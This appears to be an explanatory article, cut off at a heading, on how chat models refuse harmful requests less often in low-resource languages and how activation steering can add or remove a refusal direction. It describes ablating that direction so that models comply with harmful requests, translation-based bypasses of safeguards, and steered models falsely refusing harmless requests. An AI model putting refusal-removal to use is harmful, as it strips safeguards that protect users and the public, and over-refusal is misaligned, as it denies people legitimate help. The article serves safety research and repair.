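# Steering refusal across languages with activation directions: methods, evaluation and side effects

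## Refusal, activations and the gap between languages

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further to answer requests and to turn some down, such as requests for help with fraud or with building a weapon. A response that declines to help is called a refusal. Many chat models refuse most harmful requests in English but answer the same requests in Yoruba, Amharic or Burmese. Since 2024, some researchers have studied refusal through the numbers a model computes while it processes a request. In a method called steering, they add a particular pattern to those numbers, or remove it, and observe whether the model refuses more or less often.

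### How models learn to refuse, mostly in English

A model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, which for most widely used models are mostly in English. It gains knowledge and fluency at this stage and learns to refuse later, mainly in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers, some of which are refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. For both methods, someone has to supply harmful requests with the right responses, and harmless requests too, because a model trained only on refusals will learn to refuse everything.

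Those examples are overwhelmingly in English. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) gives several reasons. Native speakers willing to do such sensitive work are expensive and slow to recruit. Red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful answers out of a model, rarely happens at scale in smaller languages. Machine-translated English examples lack the local groups, events and slurs that make a request harmful in a particular place. Well-trained models also often refuse to translate harmful requests. Safety research itself is still strongly centred on English, according to a 2025 survey cited in *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a test of refusal in Somali.

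Training in English carries over to other languages to some extent, which is why the same models also refuse in German or Spanish. Researchers have to measure how far it carries over, and to which languages.

### The size of the gap

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts the first measurements, from 2023 and 2024. Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. The share that got past the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, rose from under 1% to 79%. Deng and colleagues found that prompts in low-resource languages produced harmful content about three times as often as prompts in high-resource ones, even when the user was not trying to attack the model.

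The most systematic recent figures come from Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They tested three open models of seven to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) in 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each. Developers seldom publish what their models trained on, so the study sorted languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages:

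- High-resource, above 1% of the archive: English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese and Japanese.
- Medium-resource, from 0.1% to 1%: Arabic, Korean, Thai, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi and Persian.
- Low-resource, below 0.1%: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

The harmful refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, fell from each tier to the next in all three models. The last column gives the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses.

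| Model | Harmful refusal, high-resource | Harmful refusal, medium-resource | Harmful refusal, low-resource | False refusal, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Mean | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

Refusal drops modestly from high- to medium-resource languages, and most of the loss comes below the 0.1% line. These are averages, though, and a language's share of the web appears to be only a rough guide to how any one model behaves in it. In Swahili, Gemma still refused 86.2% of harmful requests, while Qwen refused 22.9%. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests, slightly less than the 5.4% of harmless requests it refused in the same language. Llama refused only 57.0% of harmful requests in Japanese, a high-resource language by this definition,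 but 75.2% in Greek.

The last column helps distinguish a specific loss of refusal on harmful requests from a model refusing and answering more or less at random in a language it handles badly. In most of these languages, the models still answered harmless requests but refused harmful ones less often. The exception is Yoruba, where Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful and 39.8% of harmless requests, so it barely treated the two differently.

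A second model, GPT-4o-mini, judged which responses were refusals. People checked 600 of its verdicts and disagreed with 45. In 32 of those, GPT-4o-mini had counted a response as a refusal and the human reader had not. True refusal rates in the low-resource languages may therefore be somewhat lower than those in the table.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the same three models earlier, in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They built PolyRefuse, the dataset that Aziz and colleagues later extended, by translating English requests into 13 languages with Google Translate. They reported the compliance rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model answers.

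| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| French | 2.3% | 12.4% | 1.9% |
| Spanish | 2.4% | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| Italian | 2.6% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| Dutch | 3.0% | 16.1% | 1.7% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Russian | 3.8% | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| Arabic | 6.1% | 16.3% | 3.8% |
| Polish | 9.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
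| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

Wang and colleagues call a language safety-aligned if a given model reliably refuses harmful requests in it. Yoruba falls far short of this standard. The label always applies to a language paired with a particular model.

The two studies found the same ranking but different rates. Gemma complied with 56.6% of the Yoruba requests in the earlier study and failed to refuse 33.4% in the later one. For Llama in Japanese, the later figure was higher, at 43.0% compared with 25.0%. The requests come from the same dataset, but Wang and colleagues translated each response back into English and gave it to a different judge, the classifier WildGuard. Two studies of this kind can therefore differ by twenty points even when the model is the same.

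The studies also define the resource tiers differently. Wang and colleagues count Polish and Thai among their mid- and low-resource languages, while Aziz and colleagues put Polish in the top tier and Thai in the middle. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) argues that Yoruba is the only truly low-resource language among the original fourteen. The meaning of a claim that a method "works in low-resource languages" therefore depends on which languages the study includes.

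Machine translation may contribute to the gap by garbling requests until they no longer look harmful. But *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for four West African languages, used requests written in the target language with framings a native speaker might choose, and refusal still fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55%. The measured gap also depends heavily on what a study counts. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) counted unsafe content instead of missing refusals, and found that Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe responses to none of 75 English prompts and to 35 of 375 prompts (9.3%) in five other languages. That 9.3% is far below the failure rates above for the same model, probably partly because a muddled answer that neither refuses nor helps a wrongdoer counts as a failure when measuring refusals but as safe when measuring unsafe content.

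Not all newer models are less safe in other languages than in English. Neuwinger and colleagues gave several recent open models translated harmful requests in 60 languages. Qwen3.5-27B gave unsafe answers to 0.5% of the requests in English and an average of 0.4% in translation. Olmo-3.1-32B still showed the usual gap, with 0% in English and 13.7% in translation. Llama-3.3-70B did worst in English, at 13.0% compared with 5.3% in translation. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, stayed below 1% in every language but refused 31.8% of harmless requests worded like the harmful ones, so a small gap can come with many false refusals. Most steering experiments, though, use models from the older generation, in which the gap is wide.

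### Activations and directions

Steering changes a model's activations, which the model computes as it processes a request. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes two steps in each layer. An attention step brings in information from the current and earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron then processes each token's vector separately. The layer adds the results of both steps to the vector it received. This running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability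 for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

A chat model also wraps each request in a template, with markers that end the user's turn and begin the assistant's. Researchers often look for refusal at these markers because the model has by then processed the whole request but has not started its answer.

An activation with four thousand numbers is a point in a space of four thousand dimensions. A direction is an arrow of length one in that space. An activation's score along a direction is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. In three dimensions, for example, the activation (3, 1, 2) scores 3.4 along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Steering by addition moves the activation further along the direction, which raises the score. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction, which brings the score to zero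 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

Many researchers hold that models represent concepts as directions in activation space, and experiments have found directions for truth, sentiment, humour, topic and the language of a text. Saying that a behaviour such as refusal lies along a direction involves two claims. The weaker is that activations score differently along that direction when the behaviour occurs and when it does not. The stronger is that changing the score changes the behaviour. The weaker claim can hold without the stronger one, because a direction can track refusal without helping to cause it, just as a thermometer tracks a fever.

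A harmfulness direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones, whether or not the model then refuses. A refusal direction makes refusal more likely when added and less likely when removed. The same direction can meet both definitions.

### The finding of 2024 and its qualifications

Arditi and colleagues made the stronger claim for refusal, concluding from experiments in English that a single direction in each model was both necessary and sufficient for it. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used the differences between average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions as candidate directions, then selected one for each model. When they ablated this direction, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions began to comply. When they added it, the models refused harmless instructions.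 Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga can be dangerous.

They called their work an existence proof rather than a study of how best to find such a direction, and allowed that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. Later work supports their caution. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found a cone of directions that control refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, estimated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6. Yet steering along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing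 harmless ones, which helps explain why a single direction still works in practice. For GPT-OSS, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of only 0.16 between the harmfulness and refusal directions, so the two are nearly separate in that model.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), a study of an Indian multilingual model, points out that accounts of how refusal works inside models are based almost entirely on English and on dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models instead route each token through a few specialised parts.

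### Repairing refusal and testing its cause

People steer refusal either to make a model refuse harmful requests in languages where it now answers them or to test what causes refusal. If ablating a direction makes refusals disappear, the direction helps cause them. If ablating a direction estimated from English makes refusals disappear in Thai, the model uses some of the same mechanisms to refuse in both languages.

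A causal test and a repair can use the same arithmetic, but they have different standards of success. An intervention that makes a model refuse everything, including harmless questions about yoga, is good evidence about what causes refusal but useless as a repair. A repair has to raise the harmful refusal rate in the languages that needed it while leaving the false refusal rate there close to where it was. Ablation lowers refusal generally, so its use for safety is mainly diagnostic. Much of the published evidence comes from causal tests, and readers sometimes mistake it for evidence of repair.

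Both aims require access to the model's internals. Steering involves reading activations and overwriting them during the computation, which requires running a copy of the model with access to its weights. Customers of a hosted service can only send and receive text, so they can do neither. Aziz and colleagues therefore describe their interventions as diagnostics, not as safeguards for closed models. Outsiders sometimes cannot even tell whether a closed model refuses. When Naphade (2026), in *AIR-BENCH Live*, sent a set of harmful prompts to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the providers' moderation filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. A company could steer its own closed model, but outsiders could not check the result in the same way. Open models allow anyone to check, but they also allow anyone who can add a refusal direction to remove it.

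## Estimating a refusal direction and applying it

To estimate a refusal direction, researchers run a model on harmful and harmless requests, record its activations, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. They then run the model on new requests and shift its activations along this direction. The calculation is simple, and most of the effort goes into choosing which requests to contrast, in which language, which token and layer to read, and how far to shift the activations. Two studies of "the refusal direction" in the same model can differ in all of these choices.

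### Requests and source language

Arditi and colleagues took harmful training instructions from three public test collections and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday tasks such as rewriting a sentence in the negative. They set aside another 32 of each kind to compare candidate directions. Later studies use between 32 and a few hundred requests of each kind.

Subtracting averages preserves every systematic difference between the two sets, including those unrelated to refusal. If the harmful requests are mostly about crime and the harmless ones mostly about grammar, part of the direction will reflect the topic. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, reduced this problem by pairing each request that a model should refuse with one that it should answer, on the same topic and in nearly the same words. PolyRefuse, the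 translated dataset used for much of the multilingual evidence, has no such pairs because its harmless requests also come from Alpaca.

Researchers also have to decide whether to keep harmful requests that the model answers. Wang and colleagues dropped them in each language so that the average over harmful requests would reflect refusal. This leaves little data in languages where the model rarely refuses. Qwen2.5-7B refused 4.4% of harmful requests in Amharic, so a pool of 260 would shrink to about 11. This shortage is a practical reason to estimate a direction in one language, the source language, and apply it in another, the target language.

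Researchers usually estimate the refusal direction from English prompts. Aziz and colleagues compared an English direction with one estimated from the pooled activations of their ten high-resource languages. They removed each direction at one layer at a time and counted how many harmful requests in those ten languages the model still refused. When they removed the pooled direction at the most effective layer, Qwen refused almost none of the requests, and Gemma and Llama each refused fewer than 15%. Removing the pooled direction reduced refusals more than removing the English one in Qwen and Gemma, and by a similar amount in Llama.

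The pooled direction may work better because averaging over ten languages cancels features specific to English. However, the comparison somewhat favours pooling, because nine of the ten test languages contributed to the pooled direction but not to the English one, and pooling probably also enlarged the sample. The test did not include Swahili or Khmer, so it does not show which direction works better in those languages.

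### Token position and layer

Most studies read activations at the template markers that follow the request. These markers are the same whatever language the user writes in, so their activations are easier to compare across languages than those of the words in the request. Each combination of marker and layer gives a different candidate direction, so Llama-3-8B, with five markers and 32 layers, has 160 candidates.

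Generating full answers to test every candidate would be slow, so Arditi and colleagues used a shortcut. Each model opens its refusals in a few typical ways, such as "I cannot". They added up the probabilities that the model gave to those opening tokens and converted the sum to log-odds, which they used as a refusal score. A score of zero means that a refusal is as likely as not, and a positive score means that it is more likely than not. They then ablated each candidate in turn and chose the one that left the lowest average score on the harmful validation instructions, subject to three conditions:

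- Adding the candidate had to raise the average score on harmless instructions above zero.
- Ablating it had to leave behaviour on harmless instructions almost unchanged. The limit was 0.1 on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's next-token probabilities move from the original ones.
- It had to come from the first 80% of the layers. A direction from the last few layers might only stop the model from producing words such as "I" or "As", without touching whatever leads it to refuse.

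In nine of the 13 models, this procedure selected the last marker before the answer. In both Llama-3 models, it selected the marker that closes the user's turn. The chosen layer ranged from about a quarter of the way through the network in Llama-2 70B to more than three quarters in Qwen 72B. The position and layer selected for one model are therefore poor predictors of those for another.

Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure in other languages, with a looser KL limit of 0.2. To compile the list of refusal openings needed for each language, they gave the model harmful and harmless requests in that language and picked out first tokens that were both common in and distinctive of replies to the harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, the marker that closes the user's turn and the last marker before the answer gave the best directions. Aziz and colleagues always used activations at the final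 token and chose the layer where removing the pooled direction reduced refusal most, which was layer 15 in Qwen, 20 in Gemma and 10 in Llama.

All three studies ranked candidates by how well they removed refusal. This suits a causal test but may not suit a repair, which has to add refusal. For Llama-3 70B, the direction that Arditi and colleagues selected only just met the first condition. Adding it to harmless instructions gave an average score of 0.126, or roughly even odds of a refusal, compared with 7.681 in Llama-3 8B. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad and colleagues ablated a direction from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B but added one at layer 16. Someone who wants to strengthen refusal has good reason to choose the layer by testing how well adding a direction works.

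### Addition, clamping and ablation

Let **d** be the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average activation on harmless prompts at the chosen token and layer, called the difference of means. Dividing **d** by its length gives the unit direction **u**. The score of an activation **x** along **u**, also called its component, is **x** · **u**.

For example, a model whose activations have only three numbers might average (1, 0, 2) on harmless requests and (4, 4, 2) on harmful ones. The difference **d** is then (3, 4, 0), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives **u** = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The component along **u** is 0.6 for the harmless average and 5.6 for the harmful one. The third number is the same in both averages, so it is 0 in **d** and **u**.

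Suppose a new request produces the activation (2, 1, 5). Its component is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2, which is closer to the harmless average than to the harmful one. The three operations change the activation as follows.

| Operation | Formula | New activation | New component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | **x** − (**x** · **u**)**u** | (0.8, −0.6, 5) | 0 |
| Addition, strength 3 | **x** + 3**u** | (3.8, 3.4, 5) | 5 |
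| Clamping at 4 | **x** + max(0, 4 − **x** · **u**)**u** | (3.2, 2.6, 5) | 4 |

Ablation subtracts 2**u** = (1.2, 1.6, 0) from the activation. Addition with a steering strength of 3 adds 3**u** = (1.8, 2.4, 0). Clamping with a minimum of 4 adds 2**u** to raise the component along **u** from 2 to 4, but leaves the activation unchanged if the component is already 4 or more. The activation's third entry stays at 5 in every case because the third entry of **u** is 0.

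*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (Faruna, 2026) uses clamping to apply an English refusal direction to requests in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa. Clamping has the advantage of leaving unchanged any activation that is already high enough, but it can erase the difference between harmless and harmful requests. In the example, adding three units moves a harmless request from 0.6 to 3.6 and a harmful one from 2 to 5, so they stay as far apart as before. Clamping at 4 moves both to 4, which pushes the harmless request further than the harmful one. This component then no longer distinguishes the two requests at that layer, although the rest of the activation may still differ.

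### One layer or all of them

Researchers usually add a direction at one layer but ablate it at every layer, because the residual stream is a running total. A vector added at layer 12 is still part of the stream at layer 32, and every layer in between can respond to it. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) express this as a formula in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. If the activation at the end of the network would have been **h**, adding α**v** at an earlier layer turns it into **h** + α**v** + R(α). R(α) is the resulting change in what the later layers add, and it can strengthen or counteract the effect. One addition is therefore often enough, but in the Indian model examined in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, the effect of a harmfulness direction added at layer 10 died out before the output.

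Ablation at one layer has no such lasting effect, because later layers can write the component back. If a later layer adds (1.8, 2.4, 0) to the ablated activation in the example, the component returns from 0 to 3. Arditi and colleagues therefore ablated at every token and every layer, after both the attention step and the multilayer perceptron. This keeps the direction out of the residual stream, so any refusal that remains does not depend on it. Refusal that remains after ablation at a single layer is harder to interpret, because the model may have rebuilt the component.

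Ablation at every layer is not always necessary, however. Aziz and colleagues tested layers one at a time and almost eliminated refusal in Qwen by removing the pooled direction at one well-chosen layer. The effect was much weaker outside a band of middle layers. In Qwen, the layers after this band seem to restore little of what was removed.

### How much to add

Steering strengths are not comparable across models, because the size of activations varies between models and layers. To make models refuse, Joad and colleagues used a strength of 2.5 in Llama-3-8B, 15 in Qwen-7B and 100 in Gemma-2-9B. Some researchers avoid arbitrary units by measuring the strength against the model's own activations. Arditi and colleagues added the whole difference **d**, which is five units in the example and moves the average harmless activation onto the average harmful one. Aziz and colleagues, who let a classifier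 decide when to steer, calculated the strength from scores in high-resource languages by subtracting the 25th percentile for harmless requests from the 75th percentile for harmful ones.

Steering that is too weak shifts the activation without changing the answer. Suppose the model in the example tends to refuse once the component reaches 5. A harmful request that starts at 4 needs one more unit, while one that starts at 2 needs three. Aziz and colleagues found this pattern across languages in Qwen. They raised the strength from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25 and recorded where refusal peaked in each resource tier. The lower-resource tiers needed more strength to reach their peak, which is consistent with the lower starting scores of harmful requests in those languages. A strength tuned on English prompts is therefore likely to be too weak for lower-resource languages, where the repair matters most.

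Steering too strongly does two kinds of damage. The first is a general loss of quality, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed mathematically in a simplified model and then checked in eleven language models, using concepts such as joy, evil and depression rather than refusal. As the strength increases, the probability of most words related to the concept rises and then falls, while a few words come to dominate. The probability of unrelated words peaks and falls earlier, which leaves a useful range of strengths where the concept is prominent and the text is still varied. That range depends on the prompt.

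The analysis also shows that steering unavoidably makes the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. When the strength α is near zero, the added error is small and grows with the square of α, so doubling α roughly quadruples the added error. At very large strengths, the model gives nearly the same word probabilities whatever the user asked. This happens because a transformer rescales the final activation before choosing a word, so once α**v** is far larger than **h**, the result depends almost entirely on **v**. Milder forms of this problem also occur in newer models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B lost coherence at higher strengths under uniform steering towards honesty or compassion.

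The other kind of damage is specific to refusal. The model still writes fluently but refuses harmless requests, so fluency tests don't detect this. Faruna measured it in Qwen2.5-7B by clamping an English direction at increasing levels. The figures below combine the reported starting rates and gains.

| Clamping level | Hausa, harmful refused | Hausa, harmless refused | Yoruba, harmful refused | Yoruba, harmless refused | Igala, harmful refused | Igala, harmless refused |
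|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 5% | 4% |
| 30 | 26% | 12% | 5% | 6% | 12% | 0% |
| 50 | 45% | 34% | 17% | 10% | 29% | 6% |
| 70 | 55% | 50% | 36% | 24% | 51% | 6% |

Selectivity, the harmful refusal rate minus the false refusal rate, is a better guide to choosing a level than the harmful refusal rate alone, which is highest at the highest level in all three languages. In Hausa, selectivity is 12 percentage points at level 10, rises to 14 at level 30 and drops to 5 at level 70, where the model refuses half of all harmless requests. In Igala, it keeps rising, to 45 points. The same direction at the same level can therefore work fairly well in one language and cause almost indiscriminate refusal in another.

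These figures are rough. Each false refusal rate is based on 50 requests, so a single answer changes it by two percentage points. Faruna also read 128 of the outputs and found that models of this size mostly replied that they were unsure of the language, rather than declining because the request was harmful. The harmful refusal rates therefore overstate the gain in safety. The choice of layer may also have affected the results, since Faruna steered Qwen at layer 26 of 28. Arditi and colleagues excluded layers this close to the output to avoid directly manipulating particular words.

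In practice, researchers choose the steering strength by searching. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend finding the strength at which the output visibly breaks down, then choosing a lower one that maximises the desired behaviour within a fixed limit on lost quality. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes a binary search that tests the middle of the range, moves up if the text is more coherent than the target and down if it is less coherent, and repeats. When steering is used to repair refusal, the limit on lost quality must also cover false refusals, measured in the target language.

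Steered models can still refuse most benign requests even when the steering strength is chosen to limit false refusals. Joad and colleagues looked for the smallest strength that made a model refuse at least 90% of harmful requests while keeping false refusals under a chosen threshold. On their test set, the models steered at the reported strengths still refused at least 85% of benign requests in 31 of 33 combinations of model and direction. The set was deliberately difficult, since the unsteered model already refused half of its benign requests.

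### One direction or several

Those 33 combinations come from the experiment that found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Besides harmful requests, Joad and colleagues included requests that need abilities a model lacks, questions that treat it as a person, requests too vague to answer, and harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. For each kind, they estimated a direction from 32 requests that called for a refusal and 32 benign ones. They tested every direction on the same 200 requests, in four groups of 50: harmful and refused, harmful and answered, benign and refused, and benign and answered. The unsteered model therefore refused half of the harmful requests and half of the benign ones.

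Steering along almost any of the directions pushed refusal of both harmful and benign requests close to 100%. In Gemma, harmful refusal reached 92% to 100% and benign refusal 93% to 100%, depending on the direction. This similarity proves little on its own, since any two interventions that make a model refuse everything will look alike. Weaker steering provides better evidence, because the two rates also rose together there. They rose somewhat more gradually with directions from categories unrelated to safety.

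The directions affected how the models refused. Adding the direction for questions that treat the model as a person made the model stress that it was not human. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and several of the safety directions produced moral judgements or professional disclaimers. These differences can affect refusal counts, because one study may count a reply such as "I don't understand" as a refusal and another may not.

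The directions' effects differed much more clearly under ablation. The table gives the share of previously refused harmful requests that the model stopped refusing after Joad and colleagues removed each direction.

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest of the 11 | 0.9% | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| Strongest of the 11 | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| One estimated from all 11 kinds mixed | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

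Removing the direction for one kind of refusal usually left most refusals in place, while removing the direction estimated from all 11 kinds together disabled most of them. This suggests that the kinds share a common component, which an estimate from any single kind captures only in part. Joad and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activations into many separate features. They found a core of features common to all kinds of refusal and others tied to a particular style or subject.

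Son and colleagues found more overlap between safety refusals and refusals for lack of knowledge, such as declining to describe a person who does not exist. They used 213 groups of four matched requests, with one request to be refused and one control for each type of refusal, in three instruction-tuned models and three retrained versions of them. At the layer where the two directions agreed most, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, versus a typical 0.4 to 0.6 among the 11 kinds. The difference may come partly from the matched controls, which remove variation in topic, and partly from reporting the layer with the best agreement.

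The overlap between safety and knowledge refusals was uneven. A classifier trained to distinguish safety refusals from their controls also identified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58% to 63% on safety refusals, where chance is 50%. The parts specific to each type became prominent mainly in the upper layers. Son and colleagues describe this as a model that first commits to refusing and later specifies the grounds, which would explain why many directions can trigger refusal but produce different wording.

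### Harmfulness and refusal

None of these contrasts shows whether the direction represents the harm in the request or the decision to refuse. The two usually occur together, and if a model refuses every harmful request in the sample and answers every harmless one, the difference of means contains both. More data from the same sample will not separate them. The names used in the literature don't resolve the ambiguity, since Aziz and colleagues call their difference of means a harmfulness direction and Wang and colleagues call theirs a refusal direction, although the calculation is nearly the same.

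To separate harmfulness from refusal, researchers need cases where only one is present, such as harmful requests that the model answers. Wang and colleagues subtracted the average activation of harmful requests the model had refused from the average of those it had answered. Since both groups were harmful, the resulting vector mainly reflects the difference between refusing and answering. Adding it to the activations of refused requests made the model answer 20% to 70% of them, and subtracting it from those of answered requests made the model refuse nearly all of them.

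Other work suggests the same. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, cite a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues as showing that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, so a model can recognise harm without refusing. Wang and colleagues cite the same study and say that the model must first identify the harm, and that their refusal direction reflects what happens next. In the Indian model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, the harmfulness direction was nearly perpendicular, at every layer, to the change in activations that accompanies refusal.

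The distinction between harmfulness and refusal directions affects which one to use for a repair. Adding a harmfulness direction strengthens the model's internal signal that the request is harmful, which must still lead to a refusal, while adding a refusal direction acts closer to the response, whatever the request was. Most published directions are probably a mixture of the two, which may be why they work reasonably well but readily cause false refusals.

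### Models that reason before they answer

The experiments described so far used models that answer straight away. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, often hundreds of words long, and then answer based on it. Whether they refuse may therefore depend on that text as well as on the activations at the template markers.

Yang and colleagues tested this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open reasoning model, on 100 harmful instructions that it normally refuses. They estimated a direction by difference of means at the end of the instruction and, as a causal test, used it to steer the model away from refusal. They then varied how they handled the chain of thought.

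| Steering | Chain of thought | Harmful instructions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Away from refusal | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Away from refusal | Removed | 70% |
| Away from refusal | Written anew under steering | 94% |
| None | Taken from the steered run | 48% |

When the original reasoning was kept, steering overturned only 39% of refusals, and a direction estimated at the end of the chain of thought overturned 43%. Removing the reasoning raised the figure to 70%, which indicates that the original reasoning had kept the model refusing. When the model wrote new reasoning under steering, it answered 94% of the instructions. Giving the reasoning from the steered run to the unsteered model overturned nearly half of the refusals (last row), which isolates the effect of the text from that of steering.

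For these models, the point in generation at which steering starts matters as much as the layer. Steering during the reasoning can change the argument for a response, whereas steering that starts afterwards has to overcome reasoning that already supports one. By the same logic, a repair that adds a refusal direction should begin before the chain of thought. Yang and colleagues tested only the removal of refusal, however, and in only one model. In the samples they inspected, the unsteered reasoning tended to raise ethical objections and the steered reasoning tended to omit them. They did not check whether this held across all the samples, or whether the objections, rather than other parts of the reasoning, caused the refusals.

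## Measuring refusal and false refusal in many languages

To measure refusal in many languages, researchers translate a set of requests, collect the model's replies and identify refusals with a judge, which may be a list of phrases, a classifier or another language model. Translation and judging both introduce errors, which tend to be largest in low-resource languages. The measured refusal rate can therefore rise by ten or twenty points after steering because of judging errors, or because the model replies that it did not understand, rather than because it behaves more safely.

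### PolyRefuse and what translation can lose

Most of the multilingual evidence on refusal directions comes from PolyRefuse, the machine-translated dataset that Wang and colleagues built in English and 13 other languages. Its harmful requests come from the public collections AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023, and its harmless ones from Alpaca. Each language has the same 572 harmful test requests. Aziz and colleagues added nine languages in the same way, for a total of 23, with 500 harmless test requests in each. For each language, they set aside another 260 harmful and 200 harmless requests to estimate directions, and 39 harmful and 200 harmless requests for tuning.

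Because the requests are the same in every language, a difference in refusal rates cannot come from the subject matter, though it can come from the translation. The usual check is to translate each request back into English and have a program score, from 0 to 100, how close the result is in meaning to the original. For Yoruba, Wang and colleagues reported 72.4, the lowest of the languages they scored, while Aziz and colleagues later reported 91.8. Every other language that both studies scored also got a higher score from Aziz and colleagues, so the two studies probably used different translation or scoring tools. The scores are somewhat useful for comparing languages within a study, but not across studies.

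Back-translation also tests two translations at once, and the second can hide faults in the first. Aziz and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not show whether a translation sounds natural or whether speakers of the language would find the request equally harmful. Translated prompts also miss harms specific to a place, which culturally localised prompts are designed to cover.

Yoruba, which features in many claims about low-resource languages, uses accents and dots to distinguish words that otherwise look the same. Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) report that Google Translate does not reliably preserve these marks. For *TukaBench*, their safety test in seven African languages, they used another system for Yoruba and paid two native speakers of each language to correct the machine translations. PolyRefuse had no such correction, so some of the odd results for Yoruba may reflect damaged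 text.

Native speakers are not always available. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* extends PolyRefuse to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The reviewer was not a native speaker of any of the three, but knew Russian, which is close to Belarusian, Farsi, which is close to Tajik, and Turkish. The reviewer was least confident about Bashkir, which shares mainly loanwords with Russian.

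Even a faithful translation can change what a test measures. PolyRefuse consists of direct requests, but other tests use adversarial prompts, which wrap a request in a long role-play or a false justification. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports that 99.7% of translated adversarial prompts kept their intent, according to a model judge. Yet Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on them was 41 points higher in Bengali than in English, although refusal rates are usually higher in English. Replies that did not refuse were also less harmful outside English, which suggests that the models were worse at following the elaborate framing rather than safer. Results for direct and adversarial prompts should therefore be reported separately.

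Cutting replies short can also distort refusal measurements. Aziz and colleagues stopped each reply after 128 tokens, which cover less text in scripts that models split into many small pieces, such as the Ge'ez script of Amharic. This should have little effect on detecting most refusals, because they come in the first sentences. But it can cut off harmful content that comes later, so a reply that opens with a warning and then complies may look like a refusal.

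### Three kinds of judge

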